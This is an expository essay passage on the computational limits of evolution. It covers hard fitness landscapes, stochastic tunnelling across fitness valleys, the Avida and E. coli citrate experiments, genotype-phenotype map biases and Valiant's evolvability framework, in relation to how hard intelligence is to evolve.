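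Kaznatcheev proves a more general result about approximate peaks, which are genotypes whose fitness no single mutation can raise by more than some small percentage. Even on hard landscapes, a population that always takes the single mutation that raises fitness most reaches an approximate peak in a moderate number of steps. Finding one becomes infeasible only when that percentage is extremely small. An approximate peak can still be far less fit than the best genotype, so this result doesn't guarantee that the population becomes very fit.

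Exponentially long climbs also tend to disappear when fitness effects contain some randomness. Computer scientists have studied this with a puzzle called local Max-Cut, in which a player divides a network of points into two groups and tries to maximise the total weight of the lines between them. The player moves one point at a time, and only if doing so raises the total. This is the same as hill-climbing over two-state loci that interact in pairs, and in the worst case it takes exponentially many moves.

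Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, added a little random noise to the weights. They proved that, with high probability, no climb over n points then takes more than about n^(C√(log n)) moves, where C is a constant. This grows slightly faster than a polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The same limit holds for any landscape built from pairwise interactions with random strengths. The proof starts from the limit on how far the total weight can rise, which means that a very long climb must contain long runs of tiny gains. One move may bring a tiny gain by coincidence, but a long run of different moves is extremely unlikely to bring only tiny gains.

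Researchers have proved stricter limits for some networks. *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* proves a polynomial limit when each point has few connections, and *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) proves one proportional to n^7.83 when all n points are connected to each other. A polynomial limit can still be very large (120^7.83 is about 2 × 10^16), but Chen and colleagues note that such climbs are rarely long in practice.

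Noise doesn't always shorten the climb. In *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, Michel and Scott (2023) constructed networks on which the climb can remain extremely long even with noise, if each step may move up to three points at once. Chen and colleagues' result also doesn't cover the pathwidth-three landscape, because each unit of that landscape includes an interaction among three loci.

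Random noise may also be a poor model of real fitness effects. Kaznatcheev points out that theorists usually draw fitness effects at random because it makes the analysis easier, not because they have evidence for it. If nature instead favoured landscapes with short descriptions, Kaznatcheev would expect a significant share of them to be hard. This is a fair criticism of the random models, but it gives no reason to think nature favours such landscapes.

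The biological evidence for hard landscapes is thin. Kaznatcheev's main candidate for a hard landscape comes from a laboratory experiment in which *E. coli* were still becoming fitter after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. Their gains have shrunk slowly, following a power law, as they would on a hard landscape, but gains can shrink slowly on an easy landscape too. By one estimate, as few as 100 helpful mutations spread through the population in the first 20,000 generations, and a smooth landscape with thousands of loci would also have plenty of improvements left after 100 mutations.

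The evidence from single genes is mixed. Researchers tested 981 single mutants of a small RNA gene in yeast and found none fitter than the natural version, so that gene appears to be at a peak. Among 207 mutants of a yeast transfer RNA gene, two were clearly fitter. Kaznatcheev regards the transfer RNA gene as a possible example of a hard landscape, but a gene that isn't at a peak may be only a few steps from one. Antibodies adapting to an infection usually stop improving after only six to eight DNA changes, a very short climb, but evolution may have shaped the antibody genes to make improvements unusually easy to find.

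### Searching where there is no slope

A population can climb only where some mutation already helps. A new biological function may have no such mutation, because most sequences don't perform the function even weakly, so selection has nothing to improve. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, calculated how long a population would take to find a function in that situation.

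In the basic model, an asexual population carries a DNA sequence of length L. One ideal sequence lies at the centre of a broad peak, and the search succeeds once the population comes within a certain number of letters of it. All sequences outside the peak are equally fit, so the population drifts.

Since DNA has four letters, a random sequence differs from the ideal one at about three quarters of its positions. Drift reaches the peak in polynomial time if the peak extends that far out, but the expected time grows exponentially with L if it is narrower. When a population differs from the ideal at half its positions, for example, the next mutation has a one-half chance of hitting a wrong letter and then a one-third chance of correcting it, so it brings the population closer with probability 1/6. It spoils a correct letter with probability 1/2, so drift is three times as likely to carry the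 population away from the ideal as towards it.

Bacterial genes average about 1,000 letters. For a sequence of that length, a peak that includes every sequence within 500 letters of the ideal contains roughly 10^538 sequences. That is about one in 10^64 of all possible sequences, so a drifting population would need on the order of 10^64 mutations to find one. Bacteria dividing every 20 to 30 minutes for 3.5 billion years would go through fewer than 10^14 generations. Selection might lead smoothly to the ideal sequence, but only after the population has reached the peak.

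Searching in parallel doesn't solve the problem. If 5 × 10^30 microbes, roughly the number alive today, each tested a new sequence in every one of 10^14 generations, they would make 5 × 10^44 tests, too few by a factor of about 10^19. Sex can shorten the search by at most a factor proportional to L, the length of the sequence. Adding more peaks at random positions may not be enough either, even if their number grows exponentially with L.

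What can make the search feasible is a regeneration process. Suppose that gene duplication, or some other rearrangement of the genome, keeps producing fresh sequences that are only k mutations from the target, where k stays the same however long the sequence is. Most of these sequences drift away, but a few acquire the right mutations immediately. The chance that the next k mutations are exactly the right ones is

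k!/(3L)^k.

If k is 2 and L is 1,000, about one attempt in 4.5 million succeeds. The number of attempts needed grows only as a power of L, so a steady supply of new copies can find the target in polynomial time, even without selection. Without that supply, a single population that starts only a few mutations away will probably drift away from the target, and its expected search time is still exponential.

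Chatterjee and colleagues and Wilf and Ewens reach opposite conclusions because they make opposite assumptions about feedback. Selection rewards every correct letter in Wilf and Ewens's guessing game, while no correct letter counts in Chatterjee and colleagues' broad-peak example until half of them are right. Real functions probably fall between these extremes. Some may also be so common that a large pool of random sequences contains them, and researchers have found a new RNA enzyme in such a pool. Regeneration explains how evolution can solve a problem similar to one it has already solved, but it doesn't explain the first solution. For brains, much depends on whether each new ability was only a few mutations away from something genes already did.

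### Whether intelligence requires a peak

The theorems about hard landscapes concern the time it takes to reach a peak. Fitness rises at every step of an exponentially long climb, and a population may acquire a useful trait early on. The theorems therefore don't imply that some features are "outright impossible" to evolve, as *The computational complexity of progress*, an online essay, claims. Kaznatcheev proposes calling organisms "adapting to" their environments instead of "adapted for" them, since they may always have room to improve. Humans still have wisdom teeth and an appendix, and nobody has shown that human brains are at a peak.

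The length of the climb matters more if a trait depends on one of the last changes. In Kaznatcheev and Volgering's landscape, one locus in the first unit of the chain changes only at the final step. If intelligence depended on a locus like that, it would appear only after the whole exponential climb. Nothing we know about brains suggests this, but the theorems don't exclude it.

How hard intelligence is to evolve may also depend on the kind of intelligence. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines theories in which evolution gives animals ready-made strategies that make good decisions easy. It proves that no efficient process can reliably find such strategies in every case. If animals instead work out difficult problems for themselves, evolution has "relatively little to do" beyond selecting for general problem-solving ability. This somewhat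 favours the upper-limit argument, since a general ability needn't be the best possible solution to anything. But the result doesn't show whether general problem-solving ability is easy to evolve.

Human ancestors didn't have time for an exponentially long climb, so they must have reached intelligence by a shorter path. Other paths may have been much longer. On the 120-locus landscape, one uphill path takes two steps and another takes 2.3 × 10^18 steps. If our ancestors took an unusually short path, a typical repeat of the search would need more computation than evolution used.

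## How populations cross gaps where no single step helps

Hill-climbing stops at a local peak, but real populations sometimes escape one. Their numbers are limited, so chance can spread a mutation despite selection against it. They also contain many variants, so a second mutation can arise in an individual that already carries the first. How much this helps the upper-limit argument depends on how long the crossing takes. A gap that takes a few thousand generations to cross hardly matters, but one that takes billions would keep the traits beyond it from evolving on most planets.

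In the simplest case, two mutations, A and B, help only together. If A alone is harmful, a fitness valley separates the population from the better genotype. If A alone is neutral, the gap is a plateau, and selection still doesn't favor the first step. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculated how long an asexual population takes to cross such gaps. The time depends on the population size N, the chance μ that an individual acquires a particular mutation in one generation, the advantage s of having both mutations, and the harm δ of having A alone.

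### Drift and tunnelling

In a small population, the first mutation can drift until every individual carries it, and the second then spreads by selection. This is the process Wright had in mind. If the first mutation is neutral, the wait is about 1/μ generations whatever the population's size, because a larger population produces more mutants but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. If it is harmful, each new copy takes over with probability

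(e^δ − 1)/(e^(Nδ) − 1),

which falls exponentially as the population grows.

In a large population, the second mutation usually arises before the first has spread. A few individuals carry A, their descendants become more or less numerous by chance, and one of them acquires B before the line dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling, because the population gets from one peak to the other while nearly all its members stay out of the valley. The expected wait, in generations, is

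- neutral intermediate: 1/(N × μ × √(μ × s))
- harmful intermediate: δ/(N × μ² × s)

These formulas assume that both mutations have the same rate and that A has to come first. If either can come first, the wait is half as long.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that μ is 10^−8, s is 1% and the population is a million. Even an individual with both mutations has only about a 1% chance of founding a lasting line, because most new mutants die out by chance. One success therefore takes about 10^10 births among carriers of A. A neutral line has roughly a 1-in-T chance of lasting T generations, and a line that does grows to about T individuals, which makes about T² births in all. To reach 10^10 births, a line has to last 100,000 generations, the square root of 10^10, and one line in 100,000 does so. The population produces a new carrier of A every 100 generations, so the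 wait is about 100 × 100,000, or 10 million generations.

If A is 1% harmful (δ = 0.01), selection almost always stops its line from growing beyond 1/δ, or 100 individuals. Only one line in 100 gets that far, and it has about 10,000 births before it dies out, a millionth of the number needed. Each line therefore has a 10^−8 chance of success, and the wait is 10 billion generations.

In a population of a billion, ten new carriers of A appear in every generation, so their numbers build up steadily and the population doesn't have to wait for one lucky line. The formula for a neutral intermediate then becomes

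√(π/(2 × N × μ² × s)),

which gives about 40,000 generations. The formula for a harmful intermediate stays the same and gives 10 million.

The length of these waits in years depends on the organism's generation time. One laboratory culture of bacteria went through 33,000 generations in 15 years, or 2,200 a year (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016, *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*). For large animals, the table uses 20 years per generation.

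| Population | First mutation alone | Wait in generations | Years for bacteria | Years for large animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | Neutral | 10^7 | 4,500 | 200 million |
| 10^6 | 1% harmful | 10^10 | 4.5 million | 200 billion |
| 10^9 | Neutral | 4 × 10^4 | 18 | 800,000 |
| 10^9 | 1% harmful | 10^7 | 4,500 | 200 million |

Few large animal species ever number a billion, so the first two rows apply to them. For them, crossing a neutral gap takes about as long as mammals have existed, and crossing a 1% valley takes many times the age of the universe. Bacteria can cross either easily. A mutation counts as neutral in these formulas only if the harm it does is well below 2√(μs), which is 0.002% here.

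### Wider gaps and more of them

Some traits may need three or four mutations before any of them helps. The next table extends the example to such traits, assuming one fixed order of mutations. For comparison, its first row gives the wait for a single mutation that helps immediately. All the figures exclude the one or two thousand generations the final combination takes to spread.

| Mutations needed | 10^6, neutral | 10^6, each stage 1% harmful | 10^9, neutral | 10^9, each stage 1% harmful |
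|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^4 | 10^4 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10^7 | 10^10 | 4 × 10^4 | 10^7 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^6 | 10^13 |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10^8 | 10^22 | about 10^7 | 10^19 |

Each additional harmful stage multiplies the wait by δ/μ, which is a million here. Neutral stages lengthen it far less. In the population of a million, each neutral stage beyond the second mutation adds about 1/μ, or 100 million generations, because the earlier mutations have time to drift through the whole population. In the population of a billion, a third mutation makes the wait about 30 times longer. So gaps with several harmful stages are candidates for hard steps, the necessary transitions whose expected wait is longer than a planet stays habitable.

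These waiting times are all for one particular combination of mutations, but evolution rarely needs a specific one. If many separate pairs of mutations would each be useful, their rates add up, so a thousand such pairs reduce the wait a thousandfold. Weissman and colleagues show that the gain is smaller when the pairs share a neutral first mutation. Having M possible second mutations then shortens the wait only by a factor of √M, because the lineage carrying the first mutation must still survive by chance until a second one occurs.

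A genome of three billion letters allows 9 billion single-letter changes and about 4 × 10^19 pairs of them. In the population of a million, crossing a neutral two-mutation gap takes a thousand times as long as finding a single helpful mutation. If there are more than a thousand useful pairs for every useful single change, the population will cross gaps more often than it acquires single helpful mutations. This seems quite possible near a local peak, where few or no single changes help. Weissman and colleagues cite evidence that it happens in a surface protein of the influenza virus, but they stress that very little is known about what fraction of double mutations are helpful.

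### Small groups

Wright thought that dividing a species into small groups would help it cross valleys, and the formulas support this when the intermediates are harmful. In the 1% valley, drift of the whole population is faster than tunnelling in populations of fewer than about 1,400. A population of 500 takes about 3 billion generations to cross, while a population of a million takes 10 billion.

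Dividing a population into many small groups also gives it many simultaneous chances to cross. If the million individuals lived in 2,000 isolated groups of 500, the first group would cross in roughly 5 million generations, about 2,000 times sooner than the undivided population. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, show that subdivision speeds up crossing significantly only if the isolated groups are small enough for a whole group to cross by drift.

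The main weakness of Wright's scheme is that it requires groups to be isolated. A group in the valley is less fit than its neighbours, so their migrants can easily replace it before the second mutation occurs. In this example, the second mutation takes about 10 million generations on average to appear and take over in a group of 500. Animal groups that stayed apart for that long would probably become separate species. Wright's scheme works better for shallower valleys and higher mutation rates, where groups need less time.

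### Sex

Animals with large brains reproduce sexually, and sex can both help and hinder valley crossing. It can bring mutations A and B together from different parents, so neither lineage has to wait for the other mutation to arise. But an individual with both mutations usually mates with one that has neither, and recombination can then separate the two mutations.

Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that whether sex speeds up or slows the crossing depends on r, the chance per generation that recombination separates the two loci. Sex speeds up the crossing if r is below s, the pair's selective advantage, because the pair then spreads faster than recombination can break it up. The crossing is fastest when r is about half of s. In one example, with 10^8 individuals, a slightly harmful intermediate and a final advantage of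 5%, recombination at about that rate made the wait about 20 times shorter than without sex, while high rates made it about 200 times longer.

Genes on different chromosomes have an r of one half, far above any realistic s. For neutral intermediates, the two effects of recombination then roughly cancel out, and the wait is about the same as without sex. For substantially harmful ones, the wait grows exponentially with population size:

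log(wait) ≈ N × δ²/s.

For a population of a million, a final advantage of 1% and an intermediate that is only 0.1% harmful, the right-hand side is 100, so the wait is roughly e^100, or 10^43, generations. An asexual population would wait a billion generations. A large sexual population effectively cannot cross such a valley if the genes involved are on different chromosomes.

Srivastava and colleagues describe the same conflict on larger landscapes. Recombination speeds up the early climb by combining helpful mutations from different individuals, but it tends to hold the population at a peak once it gets there. So if the evolution of brains involved crossing gaps, then probably the intermediate steps were nearly neutral, the mutations needed were in neighbouring genes, small groups made the crossing, or a change in the environment removed the gap.

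### When the landscape moves

A change in the environment can remove a valley for a time. In the two-peak cube, a population gets stuck at Abc, with fitness 13, because adding B lowers its fitness to 11. Suppose a drought makes B useful and raises the fitness of ABc to 14. The population moves there by ordinary selection. When the rains return, ABc drops back to 11, and its fittest neighbour is ABC, at 16. Selection then moves the population to ABC, so it crosses the valley without taking a downward step.

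A temporary change gives the population another chance but doesn't guarantee that it will cross the gap. Once the rains return, all three neighbours of ABc are fitter than it is, so the population might also have lost B and gone back to Abc.

Environments change, and according to Srivastava and colleagues, experiments increasingly show that fitness landscapes differ greatly from one environment to another. They also cite simulations on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes in which change over time helped sexual populations leave local peaks, giving recombination a lasting advantage. This is encouraging because these populations have the most trouble crossing valleys on a fixed landscape. There is no general formula for how long a crossing takes, since that depends on how the environment changes. A change can also create a valley where there was none, or kill off a population before it adapts.

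### An eye with no gaps

A population doesn't need to cross a gap if it can take a path that has none. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger described such a path for the eye in a 1994 paper, *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. The patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms, producing an eye like a fish's. Each small change in shape or refraction makes vision slightly sharper, so selection favors it.

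Nilsson and Pelger measured the path as 1,829 steps, each changing one feature, such as a length or a refractive index, by 1%. Together, the steps are equivalent to changing a single feature by a factor of 1.01^1,829, or about 80 million.

To convert steps into generations, they used a standard formula for selection on a trait that varies continuously. They assumed that half of the variation was inherited, that individuals typically differed from the average by 1%, and that selection was weak (an intensity of 0.01). The trait then changes by

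0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005,

or 0.005%, per generation. Since 1.00005^363,992 is also about 80 million, the eye takes just under 364,000 generations. For a small sea creature that breeds once a year, that is less than half a million years. The estimate is pessimistic in that it treats the changes as happening one after another, although selection can improve several features at once.

The population of a million in the earlier example needed 10 million generations to cross one neutral gap, about 27 times as many as the whole eye needs in Nilsson and Pelger's model. One such gap anywhere along the path would have taken up most of the total time. Nilsson and Pelger show that the geometry of the eye doesn't require one, because an optical calculation can confirm that vision improves at each stage. But their model assumes that light-sensitive cells already exist and that every feature has a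 supply of inherited variation, and it leaves out the nerves that use a sharper image. It supports the claim that a complex organ can evolve quickly if every small improvement raises fitness, but no comparable calculation exists for a brain.

### Taking the rewards away

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested what happens when intermediate stages no longer give an advantage. The experiment used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population held 3,600 programs, descended from a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any of nine logic functions.

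A program that performed one of these functions ran faster. The easiest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they agree. The programs had only one logical instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times, in coordination with many other instructions.

When all nine functions earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 did, even though those populations produced about three-quarters more genotypes on average. With no successes in 50 populations, the second group's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the two groups.

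No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The researchers also removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of 360 populations overall. It always relied on many instructions that had evolved earlier for other functions. In one population studied in detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of these also served simpler functions.

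This population also crossed a valley. Its line of descent reached EQU in 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that genotype, but one of their offspring acquired the mutation that produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

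Lenski and colleagues' results don't show that deep valleys are easy to cross in nature, because a particular copying error in Avida had a probability of about 10^−4, which is 10,000 times the mutation rate in the worked example. The wait at a harmful intermediate varies with 1/μ², so by that formula the higher rate alone makes crossing 100 million times faster.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that selection can build complex features at all, but it is less helpful for judging how hard a given feature was to evolve, because the researchers chose which functions to reward and gave larger rewards for harder ones. The Avida experiments show how much a graded series of rewards can matter, but we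 need evidence from animals to tell whether early forms of cognition earned similar rewards.

### Fifteen years or nine weeks

The best-studied case in living organisms comes from an experiment that Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each day, researchers move some of the cells to fresh medium containing a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, cells in one population began to use the citrate weakly. By 33,000 generations, their descendants could use all of it and dominated the population. The other eleven populations still hadn't evolved the trait some twenty years later (Minnich and Hovde, 2025, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*).

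The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traces the trait to a duplication that placed a copy of this gene next to a switch that works in air. The protein exports a useful compound, succinate, for each citrate it brings in. A second mutation turned on another transporter, which recovers the succinate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that strains engineered with just these two changes can use citrate fully.

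If two mutations were enough, why did they take 15 years to arrive? To find out, Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples of the population. Citrate use evolved again only rarely, and never in samples from before generation 20,000. It evolved more often in later samples, especially those from the branch that had produced it the first time. Blount's group concluded that the trait depended on earlier mutations, which had made it easier to reach.

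*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) tested this by inserting the activated gene into strains from different times. In the original ancestor, it seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest effect the method could detect. In the strain where it first evolved, the duplication raised fitness by about 2%. It lowered fitness in 11 of 23 other strains from the population's history, and by more than 20% in five of them.

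The first step was therefore probably beneficial initially, but so slightly that lineages with more helpful mutations would have displaced any cell that took it. Some of the mutations that won this competition then made the step harmful, creating a fitness valley that later mutations removed. By then the population was adapting more slowly, so a lineage with a small advantage could survive long enough to gain the second mutation. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes a somewhat different history, in which citrate use was harmful until the bacteria had adapted to feeding on acetate released by other cells. The estimated 1% benefit in the ancestor is too uncertain to rule this out.

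Van Hofwegen and colleagues thought the long wait had more to do with the conditions of the experiment. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or with just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, leaving only citrate for the rest of the week. This produced 46 independent citrate-using mutants, nearly all within nine weeks and some after as few as 12 generations. The mutants they sequenced had activated the same transporter gene as Lenski's bacteria, through the same kinds of genetic change.

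Strain differences complicate the comparison. In flasks with the same amount of citrate as Lenski's, citrate users appeared within nine weeks in 15 of 16 cultures of the K-12 strain, but in only 6 of 12 cultures of Lenski's ancestral strain. The citrate users from Lenski's strain grew only weakly on citrate because that strain, unlike K-12, can't recover succinate without the second mutation. When researchers deleted the succinate transporter from K-12, they obtained only one citrate user, which took 134 days to appear.

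Minnich and Hovde argue that the 15 years can be explained without contingency. They put the chance of a cell having both mutations at about 1 in 10^14, and roughly 10^14 cells had grown in Lenski's experiment by then. But their calculation assumes that both mutations arise without help from selection, whereas in Lenski's population the second arose after the first had already become beneficial. Minnich and Hovde also expect that all twelve populations would have evolved the trait quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. They haven't tested this, because their own cultures went a week between transfers instead of Lenski's one day.

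The two sides disagree more about what to call the result than about what the bacteria did. Under Lenski's daily routine, the population's history mattered because the first step raised fitness by 1% or 2% at best and lowered it in many strains. When cells had to live on citrate for days at a time, the same step let a cell grow while others starved, and Lenski's own ancestral strain took it within nine weeks, without 20,000 generations of preparation.

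For the upper-limit argument, this is evidence that an engineer who controls the rewards can shorten a search enormously. Lenski's bacteria took 15 years to evolve an ability that Van Hofwegen and colleagues could obtain in weeks, even though both groups relied on random mutation. But Van Hofwegen and colleagues knew which ability they wanted and which food would reward its first weak form. An engineer trying to evolve intelligence would have to work out what would reward the first weak forms of intelligence.

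## How development and learning reshape the search

Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, but their effects on its body follow patterns. The genotype-phenotype map, the way chemistry and development turn genes into traits, makes some changes in traits common and others almost impossible. If these patterns tend to favour useful changes, as Baum thought, evolution searched better than its wastefulness suggests. Many animals also learn, so they can try out many behaviours in one lifetime with the same genome.

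### Drifting towards an exit

Around 1970 the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury argued that too few proteins have ever existed for mutation to have had a real chance of producing a working one. The biologist John Maynard Smith replied that evolution needs only a network of working proteins linked by single mutations. He compared it to the word game that turns WORD into GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers conclusively demonstrated such networks four decades later.

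RNA, a chain molecule similar to DNA, shows how large these networks can be. The chain folds as its letters pair up, and researchers usually treat the pattern of pairs as its phenotype. A chain of 30 letters has 4^30, or about 10^18, possible sequences. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) reports that they fold into only about three million patterns. That is an average of nearly 400 billion sequences per pattern. Sequences with the same pattern form one or more neutral networks, along which a population can drift without losing fitness. As it drifts, different patterns come within reach of a single mutation, so a population with no improvement available at one point on the network may find one at another.

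Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, calculated how much this helps when each phenotype has a random fitness. Let E be the number of different phenotypes that lie one mutation away from some genotype on a neutral network. The network is a peak only if its own phenotype is fitter than all of them, which has probability

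1/(E + 1).

This is the House-of-Cards formula with neighbouring phenotypes in place of neighbouring genotypes. A network that borders on 9 other phenotypes has a one in ten chance of being a peak, and one that borders on 999 has a one in a thousand chance. Large networks usually border on more phenotypes than small ones, so they are rarely peaks, and those that are tend to be very fit. But if the networks border on few phenotypes, there is probably no uphill path to the fittest phenotype.

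A 2022 study by Greenbury and colleagues, which Srivastava and colleagues discuss in their review, looked for such paths in computer models of folding RNA, folding proteins and self-assembling tiles. The researchers gave each phenotype a random fitness, made a randomly chosen target the fittest, and searched for a series of single mutations that reached it without ever lowering fitness. This condition is looser than the one for accessible paths in earlier sections because it allows neutral steps. In most of the models, a path existed more than 60% of the time. For natural RNA shapes of 20 to 40 letters, nearly every search that ran to completion found one. Without neutral steps, the success rate for these shapes fell to between 27% and 63%. In two of the protein models, a path existed at most about 1% of the time.

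Assigning fitness to shapes at random is a harsh test, because similar shapes probably have similar fitness in nature. Under random fitness, populations often missed the paths that existed. In one set of Greenbury's simulations, they climbed to the target about 30% of the time with 20-letter RNA and almost never with 40-letter RNA. When fitness instead depended on how closely a shape resembled the target, every run that finished succeeded. Neutral networks kept a path to the target available, but with longer molecules, populations needed fitness to rise with similarity to the target in order to find it.

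### A bias towards simple shapes

Some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that the most common folding pattern of 20-letter RNA has about 10^10 times as many sequences as the rarest. For 100-letter RNA, the estimated ratio is more than 10^50. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* finds that genotypes are unevenly distributed among phenotypes in models of RNA, proteins and self-assembling tiles, even when one genotype can produce several phenotypes.

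Johnston and colleagues explain which phenotypes are common by adapting the story of monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing at random on a typewriter with M keys has a 1/M^1000 chance of producing any particular string of 1,000 digits. If a computer instead runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce the string 010101… by typing a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, which has a chance of 1/M^21. Development resembles the computer because it carries out the genome's instructions for building an organism. Random changes to those instructions therefore produce simple, repetitive structures far more often than irregular ones.

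Johnston and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the probability P that a random genotype produces a given phenotype:

P ≤ 2^(−aK − b).

K is an estimate of the length of the phenotype's shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. Each extra unit of K lowers the limit by the same factor, so a complex phenotype can't be common. Because this is only an upper limit, a simple phenotype may still be rare.

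They tested the idea by evolving sets of tiles that assemble themselves into shapes. Every shape made of exactly 16 tiles had the same, highest fitness, so selection didn't favor any of them over the others. There are about 13 million such shapes, yet the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30% of the outcomes. Protein complexes in nature show a similar excess of symmetry. Random sampling of RNA sequences also predicts fairly well how often different folding patterns occur in living things, even though it ignores selection.

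These are all molecules or models of molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a toy model of development. It also warns that evidence from real developing organisms will be much harder to obtain.

A preference for simple structures could speed up the evolution of brains, which contain many copies of similar circuits. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, found that simulated evolution reached its targets, mostly grids of zeros and ones, sooner when mutations favoured simple changes. This bias helps only when good solutions are simple, and makes complicated ones harder to find. Manrubia and colleagues likewise caution that the map doesn't necessarily bias variation towards what most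 benefits the organism.

### When common beats better

Suppose mutation produces a useful phenotype about once every 100 generations, and a much better one about once every 100 million. The useful phenotype will have taken over the population long before the better one appears. If the better one is hard to reach from there, the population may never acquire it.

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, showed this happening in simulated RNA. The waiting time for a phenotype was roughly inversely proportional to how often mutation produced it, and the waits in one simulated system ranged over ten orders of magnitude. They conclude that "the fittest may never arrive". When they let a population evolve towards either of two improvements, with no single mutation leading from one to the other, the one that mutation produced more often usually took over, even when the other was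 much fitter.

Neutral networks can also delay a population. Srivastava and colleagues describe biomorph simulations in which 68% of climbs ended on a local peak and the other 32% were still wandering across a neutral plateau after a million steps. Very few reached the target, although uphill paths to it usually existed.

The chance that a re-run of evolution would produce intelligence depends partly on how often its genotype-phenotype map produces the necessary traits. An engineer who chose a different encoding would raise or lower those odds.

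### What selection can and cannot learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a way to work out which abilities selection can build at all. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism receives n yes-or-no signals, such as whether each of n proteins is present, and has to give a yes-or-no response. An ideal function f gives the best response to each combination of signals x, and the organism's genome encodes a function r. With yes written as +1 and no as −1, the organism's performance is

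Perf(r) = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x),

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of r, and selection compares their performance over a limited number of experiences. Selection acts only on total performance and keeps no record of which responses were wrong. A class of functions is evolvable if a population can get close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, with a population size and a number of generations that grow no faster than a polynomial in n.

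Two kinds of function show how much this restriction matters. A conjunction outputs yes only if all the signals in some set are yes. An odd parity function outputs yes if an odd number of them are. Suppose the relevant signals are numbers 1 and 4, all combinations are equally common, and each mutation can swap one signal for another.

| Signals the organism uses | Performance if the ideal is a conjunction | Performance if the ideal is a parity function |
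|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

With the conjunction, each correct signal raises performance, so selection can find the correct ones one at a time. Only about n² mutations are possible at each step, few enough for a population to test. Valiant proves that conjunctions like this one are evolvable when all combinations of signals are equally common.

With parity, an organism that uses one correct signal does no better than one that uses none. Other ways of responding also gain little, because the squares of any function's performances against all 2^n odd parity functions of n signals add up to at most 1. With 100 signals, a function can therefore score above 0.01 against no more than 10,000 of about 10^30 parity functions. The differences in performance are too small to guide selection unless either the population size or the number of generations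 grows exponentially with n.

In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman worked out exactly how powerful this kind of evolution is. Feldman considered a learner that can't see individual examples and can only propose a function and find out approximately how well it correlates with the ideal one. Computer scientists call this a correlational statistical query. Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense if and only if a learner can master it with a polynomial number of these queries. One half of the proof is easy, because measuring a variant's fitness amounts to making such a query. For the other half, Feldman designed genomes in which the surviving mutations record the answers, so that selection carries out the learner's procedure step by step. Nobody has shown that real genomes are organised this way. Feldman and Valiant remark that attempts to show that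 evolution can do more than learning have not succeeded.

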